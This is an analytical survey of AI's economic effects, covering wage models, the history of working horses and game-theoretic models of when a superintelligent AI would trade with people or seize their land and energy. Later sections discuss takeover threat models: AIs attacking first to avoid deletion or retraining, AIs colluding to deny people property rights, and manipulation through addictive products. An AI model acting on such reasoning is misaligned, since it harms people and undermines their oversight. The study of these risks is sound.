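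In this model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so any such work done only by people would hold back the whole economy and become valuable enough to justify using compute on it. People can still work alongside AI on these tasks or do supplementary work.

A worker's wage then settles at the value of the compute that the worker saves. If A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, a worker who competes with AI earns A × α, where α is the compute needed for the worker's most compute-intensive task. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace a plumber, and each unit could earn $6,000 a year doing something else. The plumber then earns $60,000 a year. Employers wouldn't pay more, because AI could do the job for that price, and competition between them keeps the wage from falling below it. People whose supplementary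 work has not been automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them. If they earned more, it would be cheaper to automate their work.

Restrepo argues that AI and people can't keep specializing in different jobs when only AI is growing, because the economy would have more and more of what AI makes and a fixed amount of what people make. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which might suggest that AI would leave some jobs to people. But in standard trade theory, only one of two countries has to specialize, and a very large country may have to make both goods.

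To see what happens to wages in that case, suppose the Freedonia of the hot dog example grows until it eats millions of hot dogs a day. Sylvania can't make that many, so Freedonia makes hot dogs as well as buns. The price of a hot dog settles at 2.25 buns, which is what Freedonia could make in the 36 minutes it takes to make a hot dog itself. Sylvania needs an hour to make one, so an hour of Sylvanian work earns 2.25 buns. Sylvania still specializes and gains from trade, and its wage equals the value of the Freedonian labor it replaces.

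In Restrepo's model, wages are higher on average after AGI than before it. To see why, consider a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AI and work the way people did before. They would produce as much as such a group used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would increase total output. But competitive markets in the model already allocate work so that no such move can increase output, so the group must be earning at least as much as before. The zone plays the same role in this argument as the Sylvanians' option of making their own lunch.

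This result is about the average, and some workers could lose badly. It also compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all, not with the year before AI learned the last human job. People who can do a bottleneck task that AI can't yet do may earn a large premium because their skill is scarce. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, AI takes over gradually and total wages rise throughout. But if compute is plentiful and only the lack of better algorithms holds automation back, a breakthrough can suddenly end a group's premium. Average wages could then be higher than in the distant past but much lower than a year earlier.

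In the long run the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, tends to zero, because output grows with compute and wages do not keep up. Restrepo gives an upper limit for it:

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute here means the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. Suppose all 8 billion people work and replacing each takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of the range Restrepo quotes for the human brain. Human compute is then 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second.

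| Machine compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labor share |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | almost 100% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 50% |
| 8 × 10²⁹ | 1% |
| 10⁵⁴ (the long-run figure he quotes) | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ % |

The limit has no practical effect at today's level of compute, and lowering it to 1% would take about 30 doublings of compute. If replacing a person took only a hundredth as much compute, about 23 doublings would be enough. These figures use the capacity of a brain as a rough estimate of the compute needed to replace a person, but an AI might need much more or much less.

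Wages can keep rising even as the labor share falls. In another version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology makes each unit of compute more productive. Workers who save compute therefore become more valuable. For example, if compute grows by 20% a year and the parameter for how fast new ideas get harder to find is 2, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%.

A person's wage determines whether they can live by working, while the labor share is a rough guide to how much everyone else would lose if people stopped working. In Restrepo's model, people can earn a comfortable living while contributing almost nothing to total output. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". So even if he is right about wages, the owner of most of the world's compute would have very little reason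 to protect people for their usefulness.

### When land and energy are scarce as well

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI in 2025, argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence. He guessed the chance of this was about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He was not predicting that people would starve, since they could also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

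Barnett uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labor, including AI labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and T is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. If labor, capital and land all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same. But investment can't produce more land. If labor and capital grow n-fold on the same land, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ.

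If c is 0.1, an invented value, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital halves wages, and a millionfold increase cuts them to a quarter. Better technology could easily offset that loss. Barnett thinks it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, when innovation outpaced population growth. He also sees a risk of an early crash if copies of AI multiply much faster than the factories and railroads they need to be productive.

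He is pessimistic about wages in the long run because technology has limits. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must slow down at some point, and after that, adding more AI workers to the same land and energy pushes wages down.

The equation has a harsher consequence for anyone who has to rent land to eat. Technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so how much land a day's wage can rent depends only on the amount of land per worker. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, nearly all of it AI, a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land, however good the technology is. People could then afford food only if they found ways to grow it on far less land.

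In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the shortage of labor pushes wages back up. If AI could replace the missing workers, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett expects that to be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive, since people get tired and did not evolve to be productive in a modern economy.

Barnett and Restrepo make different assumptions about what is scarce. Restrepo's claim about average wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so that each extra unit of compute produces as much as the one before. Barnett adds inputs, such as land, that both people and machines need and nobody can make more of. In his model, a unit of compute becomes less valuable as compute accumulates, and the wage of a worker who saves compute falls with it. Retreating to a zone without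 AI no longer helps, because the people there would have to outbid the AI economy for land.

Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in this case. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that total income from labor and land would still rise, although people who own no land could still be worse off.

Barnett's assumption is more realistic in the long run, at least for an economy confined to Earth. The industrial expansion that Binder describes could make the long run arrive much sooner, because its solar panels would need so much land. But the equation gives no dates, and Barnett's odds are his personal judgment.

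### Whether chips or physical work could protect wages

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argued that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI gets. In his example, an AI using one unit of compute for a doctor's appointment produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at seeing patients.

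This depends on compute being scarce enough for engineering to use it all. With much more compute, the engineering jobs worth $2,000 would run out and AI would start seeing patients. A human appointment would then be worth a fifth of an AI appointment and earn about a fifth of the price. Smith replies that a richer society will always find more valuable things for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using it as a doctor will rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level and rises only when technology improves.

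Smith does not claim that good jobs are guaranteed, because they depend on some constraint that applies to AI and not to people. A shortage of chips is such a constraint, since human brains don't run on chips. But people also need energy, and Smith says that the owners of AI might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. On a smaller scale, agricultural businesses use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short.

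Smith doubts that would happen, for two reasons. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that chipmaking has bottlenecks of its own. He also expects governments to tax AI owners or limit AI's energy use before people starve. When he reposted the essay about two years later, he called for laws to keep data centers from using too much of the land and energy that people need. So he agrees with Barnett about the danger, and mainly disagrees about whether governments will let it happen.

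Physical work might protect wages too. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that tasks like walking and handling objects are often much harder for computers than mathematics. In his numerical example, cognitive and physical work each account for half of output, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years, and the labor share falls from 100% to 50%. It stays there until about year 92, when there is enough compute to automate the physical work too, and then drops to zero.

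If an essential physical task could never be automated, or if compute stopped growing before the task was automated, labor's share of income would stay above zero. In the first case, with a fixed number of workers, wages would grow as fast as the economy, and the people still doing that task would become very rich.

Bara says his model differs from Restrepo's by giving cognitive and physical work different costs, but Restrepo's model already lets costs differ between tasks. The long-run result changes because Bara allows an infinite cost or a ceiling on compute. His evidence that physical tasks are expensive for computers is a good reason to expect a delay in automating them, but not to think that machines can never do what a human body does on about 100 watts. The dates in the example aren't forecasts, since it includes only about 500,000 full-time workers.

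### What happened to working horses

Horses were once essential workers, and for a long time new technology created more work for them. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that a horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart, but demand for transport grew so much that canals didn't put horses out of work overall. Railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were also needed to carry rail passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

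The internal combustion engine then arrived, and it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1958 it had fallen below 3.4 million, according to the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). About two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than 10 days that year.

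Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. In the essay's simplified example, a horse can plow 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight a day, while a tractor can plow 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of freight and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should do some of the plowing. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor can move another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra freight earns $1, say, and keeping the horse costs $1.50 a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

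The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save horses, because feed was only part of the cost of keeping them. Smith thinks that the land for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses mattered more. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in caring for animals. Tractors also freed land. Horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 but from only 5 million in 1960. So a worker's wage can fall below the cost of their upkeep even while food is getting cheaper, and without the extreme land shortage that Barnett describes.

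Farmers' attachment to their horses softened the decline for a time. Many kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and in 1940 the number of horses and mules slaughtered at federally inspected plants was only 6% of the number that disappeared from farms. By 1956 the figure was 49%, and most of the meat became dog and cat food.

The United States has about 6.65 million horses, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* of 2023. That total includes all horses, so it isn't directly comparable with the farm figures. Far fewer work on farms, about 700,000 a century after 1915, according to a figure quoted in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026). The *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (American Horse Council Foundation, 2024) explains that people now keep horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. Registrations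 of Thoroughbred foals rose from 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while working horses were disappearing.

Most of the jobs that remain for horses require being a horse. Some human jobs may survive for the same reason, because customers want a human musician, athlete or priest. These jobs would depend on customers who like humans and have money to spend. An AI with no interest in people would not pay extra for a human violinist.

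Many economists reject the comparison with horses, among them Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should do better:

- **People and AI are good at different things.** An engine was about 100 times better than a horse at every job a horse did. An AI might be worth 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists, so people can specialize.
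- **People can use new technology.** Farmers earn a good living despite cheap food because tractors let them produce so much more, but a horse can't drive a tractor.
- **People own the AI.** They will spend the proceeds partly on things that other people make, just as they spend the savings from free internet search on restaurants and healthcare.

He supports the first point by noting that even workers with and without college degrees are not perfect substitutes, so AI and people are unlikely to be. But this doesn't remove the limit on wages in Restrepo's model, which already allows AI to be much better at some jobs than others. If an AI can do the work of only two human economists, people can move into economics, but each will earn at most half the cost of running the AI. Whether they can live on that depends on how much the AI costs to run.

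The second reason is strong as long as people with machines remain more productive than the same machines with an AI in charge. Tabarrok says his argument would fail if fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to incomes or technological progress, but he considers this unlikely.

His third reason depends on an assumption that is in doubt when AI systems pursue their own ends. Smith makes the same assumption in his essay, and one of the worries he lists is that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. But unlike horses, people start out owning everything, which is an important advantage.

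### Human work in late 2026

Human labor is still very valuable. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The decline fits Restrepo's prediction, but labor's share can fall for many reasons, and it is still far from zero.

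AI's ability to do paid remote work is improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The index measures the quality of finished projects, not how many freelancers have lost work. Clients who can't tell in advance which projects the AI will do well still need someone to check the results.

Checking and related tasks may already be a bottleneck in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and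 software releases by only 30%. If people still have to review code and decide what to release, that work becomes more valuable as code gets cheaper, at least until AI can do it too.

Studies of employment itself have had mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark through 2024. Both studies used data from before AI agents could complete more than a few percent of freelance projects to a professional standard, so they are weak evidence about what is happening now.

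## When a much stronger party would trade instead of take

Restrepo and Barnett both assume in their wage calculations that anyone who wants a person's work or land has to pay for it. A much stronger party could take it instead. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that trading beats leaving each other alone, not that it beats robbery. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI will trade with people who already have some guarantee against seizure, but the prospect of trade doesn't provide that guarantee.

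Economists have long studied why bandits and kings sometimes stop short of taking everything. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) applies their explanations to an indifferent superintelligence that always wants more resources. In the running example, the system makes paper clips and needs zinc, which people own. The paper works through four situations, each giving people less power over the system than the one before.

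### Sanctions and rivals

Suppose first that governments can still punish the AI. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can ignore the theft or pay to recover the zinc and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on electricity or the loss of internet access. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft.

People will punish a theft only if they lose more from the theft than from punishing it. If they lose 5 by punishing, the AI will pay for zinc worth 20 to them, because it expects a penalty for stealing it, but it will steal zinc worth 4. Thompson accepts this, since societies also tolerate some crime rather than pay for perfect enforcement. The same reasoning applies to pollution, which takes value from people without payment. However, a thousand thefts of 4 add up to a large loss, so people would need a way to commit themselves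 to punishing small offenses too.

Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighboring areas. If the local AI takes everything people make, they can move to a rival's area and work there. It may therefore take only part of what they make, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

This protection fails if all the rivals take equally much or collude, because people then gain nothing by moving. People who move can take their skills but not their farms, so an AI that mainly wanted the farms would have no reason to make the people stay.

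### A ruler with a lasting stake

Thompson next considers a situation in which one AI dominates everywhere and people cannot leave. Thompson borrows economist Mancur Olson's 1993 argument that a ruler with secure control of a territory does better by taxing it than by plundering it, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Olson called the ruler's stake in the subjects' output an "encompassing interest."

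Three amounts matter:

- S is what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything.
- T is what it gets in each period if it only taxes.
- s is what it gets in each period after it has taken everything.

Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, which is larger than s. The AI also has a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which measures its patience. A gain in the next period is worth δ times as much to it as the same gain now.

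Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T / (1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gains now by taking everything, and the left side is the income it loses next period, discounted by δ. If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least about 0.74.

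| δ | Value of taxing forever | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, hoping such AIs would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because impatient rulers are the ones who plunder.

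A patient AI ruler could still treat people terribly. Thompson's reasoning also covers slavery, in which the AI would provide food, healthcare and education, and avoid torture, to the extent that doing so raised output. The model treats humanity as a single producer, so it leaves out people who cost more to keep than they produce, such as many who are very old or seriously ill. A ruler that cared only about output would have no reason to keep them alive unless their deaths made everyone else work less.

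### When land is worth more than the people on it

Thompson treats s as whatever the AI can still take from people who have lost most of their reason to work. But an AI that takes everything also gets the land, water and power supplies that people were using, and it can put its own machines there. The income from those machines belongs in s too. Thompson's paper doesn't consider what happens if that income is large, but one can find out by changing s in the same inequality. With S and T still at 100 and 30, the results are:

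| s | Patience needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | no δ is high enough |

Once s reaches T, the AI gets more now by taking everything and at least as much in every later period, so taking is better than taxing however patient the AI is.

Patience can also work against people. Suppose that removing them and building machines in their place takes so many resources that S is −200, but that s is 40. An impatient AI would keep taxing people, but one with a δ above about 0.96 would replace them, accepting the initial loss to get an extra 10 in every later period. In this variation, the long-lived, patient system that Thompson finds reassuring is the dangerous one, and building short-sighted AIs would make people safer.

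Thompson defends the assumption that T is larger than s by comparative advantage. The AI's computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines, so it would gain by leaving people to mine the zinc. This is a good reason for the AI to want someone else to do the mining, but it doesn't show that the AI would get more from land with people on it than from the same land without them.

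The world's farms and pastures amount to about 6,000 square meters per person. By a rough calculation, solar panels on that much land would produce an average of about 250 kilowatts, which would sell for about $110,000 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of the panels. That is about eight times world economic output per person, which is roughly $14,000. But there is nowhere near enough demand to sell that much power at today's prices, and an AI that needed more land for panels could start with deserts.

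Thompson's assumption is therefore plausible while unused land is plentiful and human workers are hard to replace, but becomes less plausible as industrial expansion fills that land and raises demand for energy.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, an AI has no lasting stake in what people produce. It has one chance to take from them, perhaps because many other AIs have claims to the same zinc. Thompson's solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

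People move first and choose how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI has two better options. It can ignore them and use its time elsewhere, which is worth I, or pay them now for zinc they will produce later. The zinc is worth E to the AI, but the wait reduces that value to βE. The AI pays in advance if β is at least I / E. For example, if E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8.

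People are better off here than under the taxing ruler because they receive a full price, although Thompson presents the situations as getting steadily worse for them.

The bargain works because nobody can steal zinc that people haven't produced yet. But the land is already there to take, and if its value to the AI exceeds I, ignoring people is no longer the AI's best alternative. The AI might also force people to work. A later note to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues more generally that a superintelligence doesn't have to pay people for goods if it can force them to produce the goods or take their resources.

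Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through side effects such as pollution. People might pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. That works between two companies because both want money, but it is hard to see what people could offer a system that has no use for anything they own or do.

Thompson concludes that an AI would plunder without restraint only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. Great strength and indifference are therefore not enough to make plunder profitable. But impatience is necessary only if people are worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

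### Building a better trading partner

Nate Soares argues that even a valuable trading partner isn't safe if the stronger party can build a better one. People keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If meat grown in factories becomes cheap enough, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

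This is a serious objection to Thompson, because a good enough replacement would raise s above T. But an AI that can build its replacement workers out of desert rock and run them on desert sunlight can have them without touching anyone, just as a mine would be a better source of atoms than the people in Yudkowsky's famous line. People would then lose their income from the AI but not necessarily their lives. The objection is much stronger when the replacements need land or energy that people are using.

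*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to expect that kind of competition. Companies design AI systems to do the things people do, so the paper suggests comparing them to invasive species rather than predators. A predator lives differently from its prey and needs it to survive, while an invasive species competes with the native one for the same place in the environment and gains nothing from keeping it alive.

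Replacing human workers also takes time and effort, and the existing workers already know their jobs. This could make people worth trading with for years after an AI had worked out how to do without them. In Thompson's terms, though, the delay helps people only while replacing them would take more resources than a patient AI expects to gain from the replacements.

### Ants, wolves and bees

People don't trade with ants, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that AI would trade with them. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what work they want done or promise them anything in return. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and driving other insects away from crops, and people can't get most of it by force.

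Grace estimates what an ant colony might earn. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses they might work for $5. A colony that strips the meat from a small animal in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than her estimate of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The numbers are very rough, but both sides could probably gain if they could make a deal.

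Even an ant with no useful skills could offer to leave. People would happily put a plate of honey in the garden if that kept ants out of the kitchen, and the ants would avoid being poisoned. An AI could tell people to move out of the way, which weakens the comparison to the engineers and the ant nest, where part of the problem is that the engineers can't warn the ants. But an offer to leave is worth something only if there is somewhere else to go, and an AI that wanted most of the planet's surface would leave people no such place.

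Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. Parties that can communicate also don't always trade as equals. People can communicate with dogs well enough to exchange treats for tricks, but they mostly control dogs by breeding them, training them and deciding where they live.

Other relationships between species offer some hope. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, though the wolves could easily eat the young monkeys. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. People look after honeybees because the bees pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and they pay almost no attention to plankton.

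Some optimists conclude that an AI with different goals would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater capability could make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so it doesn't by itself make killing the best option.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks power leads automatically to extermination. But people leave jellyfish alone partly because they have few other uses for that part of the sea, and they have been much less restrained with forests that could become farmland. Being useful to people in general isn't always enough to protect a species, either. Bumblebees pollinate crops too, but only half of the species found in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013. A farmer who protects them bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so nobody has the encompassing interest that Olson's argument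 requires.

### What conquerors did

Colonial history is a better test than biology, because the weaker side could talk, make contracts and offer skilled work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that comparative advantage didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more than the land.

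From 1670, the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Cree hunters and other Indigenous people in what is now northern Canada. Most of the land around the bay was too cold for farming, and the company needed people who knew how to trap animals there, so it had little reason to drive them out. The trade lasted for generations.

The outcome was very different in the southeastern United States, where white settlers wanted the land for cotton. The Cherokee farmed, traded with their neighbors, published a newspaper and had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Soldiers still began forcing about 16,000 of them to move west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died. The settlers gained the land, while the national government paid for much of the removal.

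Elsewhere, conquerors valued the inhabitants' labor more than their land, but this rarely led to free trade. From 1573 Spain required communities in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The system was brutal and lasted more than two centuries. Spain acted much like Thompson's taxing ruler, who keeps people alive for what they produce.

Spanish colonists on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola also wanted workers, but forced labor, violence and disease destroyed most of the Taíno population within about fifty years. The colonists brought in enslaved Africans to replace them. The Taíno as a group were valuable to the colonists, but each colonist could work some of them to death and expect to find other workers. This case supports Soares's point about replacement and Thompson's point about rulers without a lasting stake.

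Disease killed so many people in the Americas that its effects are hard to separate from the conquerors' choices, but these cases fit the inequality fairly well. Conquerors had a reason to leave people on land that was worth little without them, while trade and even a favorable court ruling did little to protect the inhabitants where the land was worth more. The balance could also change over time, since colonists often traded with people whose land they or their descendants later took.

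People facing AI would start from a much stronger position than conquered peoples did, because they own the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need. But some conquerors objected to cruelty on moral grounds, and an indifferent system would not.

### Growing rich within the law

Barnett thinks even AIs with very different goals would usually have no reason to take things by force. An AI that could own property could work for a wage and spend the money on whatever it wanted, and it would earn more if it were extremely good at its job. A violent takeover might fail, and the AI could then lose everything. Each ally it recruited would also raise the risk that someone revealed the plan. War also destroys things that both sides could have used.

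People could live comfortably in such an economy without doing useful work, because they would start out owning most of the capital. Barnett compares them to retired people today. Younger people could take retirees' savings by force, but they don't, partly because this would make everyone else's property less secure. Newer models would overtake older AIs too, so an AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to protect the property of people who can no longer compete.

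Barnett expects superintelligent AIs, rather than human police, to enforce these laws on one another, under legal systems that developed out of today's. This matters to the argument because a law against theft gives little protection if the thief is stronger than everyone who might enforce it.

However, people could lose their property even to a system that respects property rights. A system that understood people much better than they understood it could sell them addictive products or talk them into a series of bad deals. Each sale might be legal and voluntary, but together they could leave people with nothing. Courts already cancel some contracts that involve fraud or undue pressure, but to protect people from such a system, they would need to recognize manipulation by something far more persuasive than any human salesperson.

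### Giving AIs the right to trade

Current law doesn't allow the arrangement Barnett describes, because AI systems are property and cannot own anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this makes conflict more likely. A company can delete or retrain a misaligned AI whenever it likes, and the government will help it do so. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, which gives people another reason to shut it down.

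They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off with peace. The payoff sizes are invented.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threats would not help much, since an AI that already expects people to delete it has little more to lose. A promise not to delete it wouldn't be credible, because people could break the promise as soon as doing so benefited them. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight either, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack.

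Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides can make another one afterwards. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 that either could get by attacking.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required, but that is true only for a very patient party. With a discount factor of δ between deals, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3 / (1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties made one deal a day, they would have to value gains a year away at more than about 80% of the same gains now. That seems possible for a long-lived AI, but the result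 also depends on 5,000 being the full value of a successful attack. If the winner could use captured land and power plants for centuries, that value might be much higher.

Contracts would be useless to AIs that couldn't keep what they earned, so the proposal includes the right to own property. It also includes the right to sue over injuries, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and kept their assets. Lenders couldn't recover money from merchants in its prisons, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Portugal lost a great deal, but the Inquisition gained, so it had no reason to stop.

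The idea has a precedent, since corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their capabilities secret, because each could suddenly change the balance of power. They also point out that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines. The proposal could therefore make the kind of sanctions Thompson describes more effective.

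Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. This is useful evidence about people, but in none of these cases could either side have safely wiped out the other and done all of the other's work itself.

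The proposal is meant for AIs roughly as powerful as people, for which an attack would be risky. It also depends on people having something to sell. Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein think trade could last much longer if AIs are short of chips than if they are short of energy, which people also need. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". As in the variation on Thompson's model, the outcome depends on whether people use the resource that the AI is short of.

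Giving AIs rights could also make them harder to control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) discusses the fear that such rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. It replies that courts regularly balance conflicting human rights and could do the same here. This could work when there is time for a hearing, but not when a system is already copying itself across the internet. Any workable law would need to let people switch the system off first and hold the hearing afterwards.

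### Whether AIs would leave people out

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computing power they need to exist. It considers the objection that an AI might accept a legal system while it was weak and abandon it once it was strong, and replies that AIs would still need protection from one another. A superintelligence might keep the rules that stop its rivals from robbing it, even if it no longer had anything to fear from people.

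AIs have a good reason to keep a legal system if it protects them from one another, but that doesn't give them a reason to keep people in it. Suppose AIs produce everything, while people live on dividends and taxes. The AIs could all gain by agreeing that property rights apply only to AIs. They would stop paying people but still have courts, contracts and protection from one another.

Barnett doubts that AIs would agree to take people's property. There might be a vast number of them, with different goals and very different levels of ability, and many could be no smarter than a person. They might divide the world into workers and owners, for example, rather than AIs and humans, and an AI that owned property could find itself on the losing side. Any AI that helped take people's property would set a precedent that others could later use against it.

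The precedent would deter AIs that can't predict who will be next. But a rule that excludes people would be easy to state, because people have biological bodies, and AIs without such bodies could be fairly confident that it would never apply to them. AIs might also cooperate more easily than people do. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of one system with identical goals would act much like a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. More capable AIs might also learn to build less capable ones that share their goals, so that a few large groups would have to reach an agreement instead of countless individuals.

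How much the AIs would gain also matters. If people owned half of the world's capital and the AIs owned the rest, taking the human share would double what the AIs had. If people owned a thousandth, taking it would add only about 0.1%, and even a small risk of starting a war among the AIs could outweigh that gain. If the AIs were purely self-interested, people might be safer with a small share than with a large one, as long as it included enough land and energy to live on and nobody else badly needed those resources.

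## How institutions could stop depending on people

People might hand decisions to AI systems one after another, each time for a good reason, and later find that they can't take those decisions back. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of on them. This can happen without any single especially powerful AI and without an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize effectively all power from people.

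### Giving decisions to better decision-makers

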